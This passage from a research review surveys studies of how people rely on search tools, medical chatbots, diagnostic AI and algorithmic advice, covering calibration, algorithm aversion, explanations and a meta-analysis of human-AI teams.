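All these differences are significant, which is good evidence that ranking quality can matter to users. But quadrupling average precision increased the number of relevant documents saved by only about half. In the quarter of topics where the engines differed least, the number saved did not differ significantly.

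The students also passed over many correct results. With the good engine, 45 percent of the first ten documents were relevant, but students saved only about half of those. The list showed titles without extracts, so they may never have opened the others. They may also have disagreed with the benchmark's judges, who often disagree with each other. Scholer and Turpin cite an average overlap of about 45 percent between the documents that different judges call relevant. Users who decline a document marked relevant are therefore not always overlooking a correct answer.

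### Making up for a poor tool

People can also work around bad results. In *User Adaptation*, Smith and Kantor had 36 people look for good sources on 12 topics using what they believed was Google. For four of the topics, one group got results that started at Google's 300th, presented as if they were the first. Another group's results mostly started there too, and a control group got normal results.

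Smith and Kantor concluded that people given poor search results were as successful as the control group in the same amount of time. Those whose results were always poor entered more queries per minute. Both groups given poor results were better at spotting the few good sources that appeared. The share of displayed good sources they marked rose by more than 35 percentage points compared with the control group.

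The experiment shows clearly that people changed how they searched, but not that this made them "as successful" as the control group. People whose results were always poor found an estimated 0.6 fewer good sources per topic than the control group, and the average across the experiment was only 1.7. The standard error implies a range from about 1.4 fewer to 0.2 more, so a serious loss is quite possible. A larger share of the sources they marked was also bad.

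People can make up for a poor tool by working harder, which helps explain why better tools can look useless. If they get the same result with either tool, a count of successes will show no benefit from the better one, even though it saves effort. Smith and Kantor note that people in Turpin and Hersh's question-answering experiment entered three times as many queries with the worse engine. Developers without a ranked list may also work harder, for example by adding more breakpoints.

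### Accurate recommendations of things people know

McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* that the focus on accuracy scores had led recommender research in the wrong direction. Researchers usually tested these systems by hiding some of a person's past choices and checking whether the system could predict them. A travel recommender would score well for suggesting places the person had already visited. Scoring each item separately also gives full credit to a list of ten nearly identical books, although the reader may want only one. McNee and colleagues wanted researchers to judge the list as a whole, and to consider whether it surprises people or suits their purpose. The paper makes this argument without an experiment, but the problem it describes also arises when a bug localizer suggests a file the developer already has open.

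### Members of the public with a chatbot

A language model can be highly accurate on a medical case and still leave its user with the wrong answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source and usually chose a search engine.

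| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | Just under half | About the same as people with a model |

People given a model were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

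The conversations show that information was lost at two points. First, people often left out important details. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, users began with only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, compared with 95 percent of cases when given the full scenario. In the conversations where they mentioned none, users did not get correct advice, mostly because the model lacked the facts.

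The second loss was larger. Only about a third of people's final answers included a relevant condition, so many people had seen one and left it out. The models typically suggested two or three conditions, most of them wrong, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. People therefore more likely failed to recognize the right condition than deliberately rejected it, though the transcripts can't show what they were thinking.

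The models were less accurate at choosing a level of care. On their own, they were right only 56 percent of the time, so even someone who followed their advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice. They were also inconsistent. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone actually in pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions. All three models are also well behind those in use in late 2026, which probably give better advice on the level of care and may ask for missing details more often. But the largest loss occurred after a model had mentioned the right condition, so more medical knowledge alone might not prevent it.

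One possible remedy for the first loss is a chatbot that asks for the information it needs. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) notes that people may not know which facts matter when they look for the cause of their symptoms. In its 130-person comparison, participants preferred a model designed to ask for context over the model it was based on, and rated it more helpful. Neither result is evidence that they reached more correct conclusions.

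### Advice without the conversation

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested how people respond to advice they don't have to obtain themselves. They showed 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only self-care. Participants then saw a prepared answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that assesses symptoms, and could change their decision.

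| Share of correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Nearly all of the measurable improvement with Ada came from self-care cases, where people had been too cautious. ChatGPT made people even more cautious. Participants in separate interviews complained that ChatGPT gave generic advice to see a doctor, so people with self-care cases may not have received the correct advice. The changes for emergencies were not significant, because few participants had such a case.

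Ada's advice was right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70 percent, so its users were fairly close to as accurate as they would have been if they had always followed it. But 73 percent of them kept their first answer, and some stayed wrong after seeing correct advice. Kopka and colleagues report that only 37 percent of people who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice from Ada switched to the right one. That figure is doubtful because they count 170 such people, but only about 141 people in the Ada group started with a wrong answer.

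The correct advice was on the screen, so people who kept a wrong answer either did not recognize it as correct or chose not to follow it. In the 24 interviews, people who were sure of their first judgment said they would not look for more information. Others distrusted ChatGPT because they thought its data were too general for medicine, and some accepted advice because it matched their own experience. Conflicting possibilities confused some people so much that they decided to see a doctor quickly.

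The researchers had also entered each patient's symptoms into Ada themselves. People who answer the questions on their own may make mistakes and get worse advice, so the benefit in everyday use could be smaller.

How much a tool can help also depends on how well people do without it. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, reports that language models alone chose the right level of care in 58 to 76 percent of cases, laypeople in 47 to 62 percent, and symptom apps in 12 to 90 percent. The gap between models and people was small, so even perfect use of the average model would have brought only a modest gain.

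### Physicians with GPT-4

In the best-known early trial, access to a language model gave physicians no clear benefit, even though they know which details matter and can judge a diagnosis better than most patients can. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, and the other half had only those sources.

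Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95 percent interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent when a researcher gave it the whole case and a carefully developed prompt.

Physicians were scored on a form that asked for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. A physician who knew the answer but wrote little could lose points, whereas a language model readily fills in every field. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had about 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with those without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial can't rule out a useful improvement in diagnosis.

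The published scores also don't show where GPT-4's advantage was lost. Every physician in that group whose transcript survived had used the model, but Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians' prompts got worse answers than the researchers' prompt did. If so, the physicians lacked some of the correct advice. Sixteen of the 25 physicians in the group had used ChatGPT less than once a month or not at all. The physicians may also have seen the right diagnosis and stayed with their own.

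*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial of 70 clinicians, addressed the first explanation with a version of GPT-4 that had built-in instructions for working with a clinician on a diagnosis. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then described where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored about 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored about 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for clinicians with ordinary sources. The model alone scored about 90 percent. Once clinicians reliably received the model's full opinion, they gained most of its advantage. The remaining gap suggests that they still missed or rejected some good advice.

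GPT-4 also helped physicians decide what to do for a patient, such as which test to order or how to discuss a treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five cases, again with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and did about as well as the model alone. They received useful advice and used it, and the main drawback was that they spent roughly two minutes longer on each case.

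These later results weaken the 2024 trial as evidence that physicians can't use accurate advice. All three trials used written cases with the facts already collected and summarized, so none shows what happens when a patient is present. They also used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

### Clear benefits in screening

AI has helped most clearly where it points to something a specialist can check immediately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their X-rays or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that finding the extra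 cancers did not lead radiologists to miss others.

Sánchez also describes a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when software flagged possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4 percent without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent with such software. Most of the additional growths in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

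In a colonoscopy, the software may flag something the doctor overlooked, and the doctor can look at it immediately. This comes close to meeting all four conditions for help. Doctors in these trials often lacked the right information without the software and recognized it once they had it. The mammography result is harder to attribute to advice alone, because the trial also changed how many radiologists read each image.

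Sánchez concludes that AI has improved performance in detection but not in open-ended diagnosis, for which the review found only one trial, by Goh and colleagues. *From Tool to Teammate* suggests that this contrast is overstated. Some of the difference may come from how the advice reaches users, since they don't have to write a prompt to see a flag on a screen.

Better results with a tool can also hide a decline in how well doctors perform without it. In one before-and-after study in the same review, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI routinely. Other changes over the same period could have contributed.

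### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own evidence

Radiologists reading an X-ray also weigh evidence that the software may not have, such as the patient's history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history.

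The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Confident predictions improved the diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not use, also improved the diagnoses. So the radiologists could make good use of additional evidence, but they used the AI's predictions badly.

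Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the best possible way of combining the evidence. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Someone who combines the evidence perfectly has *d* = *b* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the evidence they already have. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives odds of 3 to 1 that a patient has pneumonia, and the AI's prediction adds independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. The final odds should be 27 to 1, or 96 percent. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), that evidence multiplies the odds by 3, and the final odds are 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

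The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also showed correlation neglect, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own even when both came from the same features of the same image. Telling them to trust the AI more would therefore not fix the problem, because they would double-count the shared evidence even more.

These radiologists saw the AI's advice on the screen, but they partly declined it and partly misjudged how much it added. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to have a radiologist read it with the AI's help. The AI would take the cases in which it was confident.

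Doctors already consider trusting AI with some narrow tasks without a specialist's check. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a system working without a specialist correctly identified 87.2 percent of those with eye damage and 90.7 percent of those without it.

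## Laboratory experiments on trust, calibration and reliance

The radiologists who gave too little weight to an AI's predictions were reading real X-rays, where it is hard to say how much each piece of evidence should count. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied the same behavior with simpler tasks, such as guessing how heavy a person is from a photograph. In these tasks, researchers can control how often the advice is right, what they tell participants about it, and whether participants see it fail.

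### Trust that matches the tool

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude that influences reliance without determining it. Someone may trust a tool but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because using it takes more effort than it saves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated at only 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for 18 percent of the variance between people.

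Lee and See argue that users' trust in a tool should match what the tool can do, and they call this match calibration. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

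A user's trust can match a tool's average accuracy and still be a poor guide to when to rely on it. Suppose a bug localizer's first suggestion is right 80 percent of the time when the bug report includes a stack trace and 30 percent of the time when it doesn't, and the two kinds of report are equally common. A developer who expects the tool to be right 55 percent of the time is correct overall, but she will check too many suggestions for reports with stack traces and too few for reports without them. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity. They also describe poor resolution, in which large differences in a tool's capability produce only small differences in trust.

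Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe definitions of trust in automation that begin with the user having a mental model good enough to predict what the system will do. By this account, a user has to understand a tool before she can trust it to the right degree, and a bare list of file names does little to help her understand it.

### How far advice moves people

To measure reliance on numerical advice, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice and let the person revise. They then calculate

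weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and moves to 45 has a weight of advice of 5/20, or 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. When the advice comes from a single other person picked at random, the best general policy is to average the two estimates, which scores 0.5. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice.

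The score measures how much the advice influenced the user, regardless of whether it helped. Moving from 40 to 45 makes an estimate more accurate if the true answer is 60 and less accurate if it is 35. The score is also undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is then zero, so it can't show what happens when a tool confirms what the user already thought.

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of rates in 2023:

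- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a user and a tool answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. Only the tool is right on 30, and only the user is right on 10. The table compares three ways of using the advice, assuming the user never finds the right answer when both start out wrong.

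| User | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Follows all advice | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Switches on 21 of the 30 and holds firm on 8 of the 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 79 |

The third user distinguishes good advice from bad fairly well, yet gets one fewer question right than someone who follows all the advice. When a tool is much better than its user, it is hard to do better than following it every time. This strategy would look better in a study that reports only final accuracy, even though it leaves the user unprotected if the tool gets worse.

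These rates exclude cases in which the user and the tool are both right or both wrong at the start. If a tool repeats a developer's wrong guess and makes her more confident in it, neither rate will change.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance, so an intervention can look successful on one measure and ineffective on another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018. Ten took the approach behind Schemmer and colleagues' rates. Another ten used an older approach that counts all acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance and all rejection of right advice as underreliance, regardless of what the user thought beforehand. The other two used a scheme that classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or harmful.

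### Before and after an algorithm makes a mistake

Any imperfect tool will eventually give its users wrong advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of what people do after seeing this happen. In one, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

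Some participants began with 15 practice cases in which they saw how accurate the model was, how accurate they were, or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on the next ten cases. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was better than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90 to 97 percent larger when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Of the participants who saw both the model's results and people's results, 83 percent saw the model do better. Among that 83 percent, the reluctance to choose the model was statistically significant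 in three of the four studies that included a comparison group.

Part of this loss of confidence was reasonable. In the admissions study, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47 percent of the time, and participants who had seen only its results guessed 28 percent. The true figure was about 18 percent, so seeing the results had made their estimates more accurate. Participants who had seen both the model's results and their own put the model at 37 percent and themselves at 32 percent, on average. They apparently believed that the model was somewhat better, but mostly made the mistake of betting on themselves anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they were clearly more confident in it than in the human. In this study, the mistake cost only about 40 cents per person over ten predictions.

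Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The researchers found similar differences when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. The 119 academic researchers they asked to predict the attraction result expected people to prefer human advice.

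The two sets of findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen how accurate the algorithm was, and neither had Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, which also preferred the model or were about evenly divided. People therefore tend to trust an unfamiliar algorithm at first and lose that trust after seeing it make errors.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Some apparent dislike of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing an algorithm make errors also made people less likely to choose it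 over a stranger's predictions.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) lists inflated expectations as one possible reason why errors reduce trust in algorithms so much, along with doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' data support the point about expectations. People with no experience of the airline task expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it could do so for only 6.

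Even people who prefer algorithmic advice may use too little of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the algorithm's advice as based on 314 people's estimates. A participant who treated her own guess as one more estimate would give it a weight of 1 in 315, so her weight of advice should be almost 1. The average was 0.34. For advice from one random person, the average was 0.24 and the ideal 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but the algorithm's weight was further below the ideal.

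People might be less averse to an algorithm if they could use it for only some decisions or adjust its output. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to let the algorithm make all ten predictions or none. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Ranking tools already let users reject one suggestion and accept the next, so aversion to them could be milder. Some of Parnin and Orso's students gave up on their list after too many false leads. That was a mistake only if the list would still have helped, and the faulty line for that bug was 83rd on it.

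### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

If expectations affect trust, the accuracy figure that a tool's makers publish might affect it too. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,994 online participants and data from 40 real speed dates. Participants read about two people who had been on a date and predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

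The researchers built four models that had been right 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent of the time on earlier data. They told each group the true figure for one of the models, or gave no figure. They chose dates on which all four models made identical predictions, so everyone received the same advice and any difference between the groups came from the number alone.

Participants who saw a higher stated accuracy for the model changed their predictions to match the model's more often and reported more trust in it. Halfway through, all participants learned their own score and the model's, which was 80 percent. After that, the stated accuracy still had an effect, but a smaller one. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

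Participants who kept giving the stated figure some weight were not necessarily irrational. A model that gets 16 of 20 predictions right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58 to 92 percent. The stated figures came from 500 speed daters, which is much better evidence if the new cases resemble the old ones. In a second experiment, participants saw the model score 55 percent, which clearly contradicted the stated figure. They sensibly let the stated figure have almost no effect after that.

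Yin and colleagues also found that, after the feedback, individuals seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. This is sensible, since a tool's value depends on how well the user does without it. However, comparing overall scores can only help someone decide whether to follow the model in general, not which predictions to reject.

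### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

A tool can help with that decision by attaching a confidence level to each answer. These confidence levels can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the tool is right. If a tool is perfectly calibrated, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. (Lee and See use the same word for the match between a user's trust and a tool's capability.) *Discrimination*, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

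Two hypothetical advisers, Ann and Ben, are each right 66 percent of the time. Ann always reports 66 percent confidence. Ben reports 80 percent confidence on half of the cases and 52 percent on the rest, and he is right at those rates. Both advisers are therefore perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose they advise someone who is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of case. She should never follow Ann, whose chance of being right is always lower than hers, so she stays at 70 percent. She should follow Ben when he reports 80 percent and otherwise keep her own answer. Although Ben is less accurate than she is overall, this raises her accuracy to (80 + 70) / 2 = 75 percent.

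Researchers often measure discrimination by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ann's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben's is about 0.66. An adviser whose right answers always had higher confidence than the wrong ones would have an AUC of 1.

Good discrimination is useful even without calibration, provided the user learns what the numbers mean. If Ben exaggerated, reporting 99 percent instead of 80 and 90 instead of 52, an experienced colleague could still choose to follow him only when he said 99. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterward by rescaling a model's confidence levels. Li and Steyvers (2025) write in *Beyond Accuracy* that poor discrimination is harder to fix and typically requires changes to the model or its training.

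Li and Steyvers tested the value of discrimination with 110 online participants. Each watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colors was most common. After answering, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer. Four groups had an AI that was 66 percent accurate, but its discrimination, measured by AUC, varied between groups. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with excellent discrimination.

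| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Discrimination raised people's final accuracy from 67 to 78 percent while the AI's accuracy stayed the same. The AI that was right 55 percent of the time helped people significantly more than the three versions that were right 66 percent of the time but had lower AUCs.

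The last column applies a formula that Li and Steyvers derived for an ideal user, who knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence and follows it whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. The formula used here also assumes that she is equally sure of all her own answers, so real people can beat it slightly if they know when they are guessing. Participants came close to the ideal in every group and did much better than the radiologists who saw AI predictions.

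The dot task made this easier because participants learned the right answer after every animation, so they could quickly find out how reliable the AI's confidence was. A developer may not learn for weeks whether a suggestion was right, and a radiologist may never learn. An AUC of 0.99 is also extreme, because it means the AI's confidence almost perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In practice, users may also seldom have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers compared 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test and found that the more accurate ones generally discriminated better, with a correlation of 0.84.

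Discrimination can also save time. The developer in the earlier example would search for 20 minutes without help and needs 5 minutes to check a suggestion. With a tool that is right only 20 percent of the time, she loses an average of 1 minute per bug if she checks every suggestion. If the tool marks half of its suggestions as promising, and all the right ones are in that half, the marked suggestions are right 40 percent of the time. Checking one then saves an average of 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 3 minutes. If she ignores the unmarked suggestions, she saves an average of 1.5 minutes per bug, even though the tool's Top-1 accuracy is still 20 percent. Suspiciousness scores like Tarantula's don't directly indicate which suggestions are more likely to be right, since they only rank lines within one program.

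### Explanations that persuade

In many experiments, people accept more advice when it comes with an explanation, including wrong advice. Explanations could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as a well-calibrated confidence level does, if the explanations for wrong answers looked less convincing.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Some in each group received a written explanation. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

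Seeing the separate conclusions made people more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong, when the conclusions agreed, but had no effect when they conflicted. Participants had no obvious way to know that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, and in real systems it often is a good sign. But they didn't treat conflict as a reason to doubt the advice, as they should have if they took agreement as a reason to accept it.

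The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their accuracy because three quarters of the advice was right, but the explanations did not help them catch errors. With an AI that was usually wrong, the same explanations could have made their decisions worse.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' two rates to measure the trade-off between accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only listed important features. But they made people less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong, compared with no explanation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the reduction could be as small as 1 percent or as large as 25 percent.

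Some explanations avoid this problem. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations based on important features led people to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. In another study they cite, inconsistencies within an explanation lowered reliance specifically on wrong answers. They also note that people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicts reliance better than the presence of an explanation does. This fits the debugging experiments, in which developers benefited most from aids that gave them something to test in the running program.

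In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who said they made more use of the AI's explanations rated their reliance on the AI higher, while those who said they made more use of the underlying evidence rated it lower. These are correlations, so some people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes using the persuasive effect of explanations by giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, since that is when she is most likely to reject good advice. The system would need a reliable way to detect low trust, and its advice would have to be good enough to deserve more trust.

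### Making people think first

Designers can make advice harder to accept without thought instead of adding to it. They can, for example, ask users to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's, or make them wait for the tool's answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few interventions that have improved appropriate reliance, and Mishra and colleagues note that it reduces overreliance but requires more effort.

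People weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to accept wrong advice when an error would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little is at stake, as in judging the mood of a tweet. Some overreliance is therefore a sensible way to save effort. A design that forces users to think about every suggestion could use up the time the tool was supposed to save, and users may like the tool less for it.

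Forming an opinion before seeing the advice is also not guaranteed to help when the advice is very good. In the diagnosis trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their own opinion first scored slightly lower than those who saw the model's opinion first. The difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that giving an opinion first helped.

Most laboratory studies include a mild form of cognitive forcing, though they aren't designed to test it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered on their own before they saw the advice, because researchers need the first answer to measure how the advice changed it. Many workplace tools show their suggestion immediately. If answering first makes people more independent, these experiments underestimate how readily people accept wrong advice at work.

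Second opinions have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count them among the helpful interventions, but Mishra and colleagues describe a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

### Crowd workers and experts

In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, the participants were novices, often crowd workers paid a small amount for short online tasks. Nearly half of the experiments used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such designs let researchers recruit large samples, about 309 people on average, and assign advice at random. The results are therefore good evidence of how labels, confidence levels and explanations affect people who know little about the task.

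The little direct evidence available suggests that experts take less advice than other people. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. One question was whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Among participants who received algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'.

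*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this experiment, among other work, for the claim that aversion to algorithms is often stronger in experts. But the professionals also discounted human advice, so the result shows a general reluctance to take advice. Their loss of accuracy was also measured on just three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12 percent chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, which it then did, so anyone who ignored the advice was better off. However, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which expertise also reduced people's use of a decision rule and made their performance worse.

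Short laboratory tasks leave out much of what experts can do with advice. A participant who watches dots for three seconds can't gather more evidence, whereas a developer can set a breakpoint, run a test or ask a colleague. An expert who rejects a suggestion may also be relying on knowledge the tool lacks, such as a patient's history. When the AI and the participant see the same information, rejecting advice from a more accurate AI is much harder to justify.

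The experiments also differ from real use in their stakes and time scale. Yin and colleagues found that a 10-cent bonus had no effect, but warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might respond differently. Few experiments last long enough to show how reliance changes with experience, and Raees and Papangelis call for more research on this. A developer who uses the same tool for a year could learn which kinds of suggestion to trust, or could stop checking suggestions because most are right.

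Most of these experiments also ask participants to make a choice with one correct answer. A language model's proposed repair can be partly right, or right for a reason other than the one the model gives, and the user can edit it instead of accepting or rejecting it. Counting how often people switch to the right answer doesn't measure that kind of use, and Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures that do.

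## Meta-analyses of people working with AI

Any single experiment on advice can mislead, because its task, participants or tool may be unusual. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and checks which features go along with better or worse results. The best-known one on this subject, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

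### Better than the person, worse than the better party

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Those papers yielded 370 results because many of their experiments had several conditions or measures.

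To compare results on different scales, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction, it is

*g* = (average score of person and AI together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time, an AI 85 percent, and the two together 80 percent. The AI has raised the person's accuracy by 10 points, but the person would have scored 5 points higher by accepting every answer the AI gave. The pair therefore lacks *complementarity*, which means doing better together than either does alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy.) The pooled results show the same pattern:

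| Results | Number | *g* compared with the person alone | *g* compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | +0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

The 95 percent intervals for the two overall averages, 0.53 to 0.74 and −0.39 to −0.07, both exclude zero. The gain over the person alone may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers found signs that journals favor experiments in which AI helps people.

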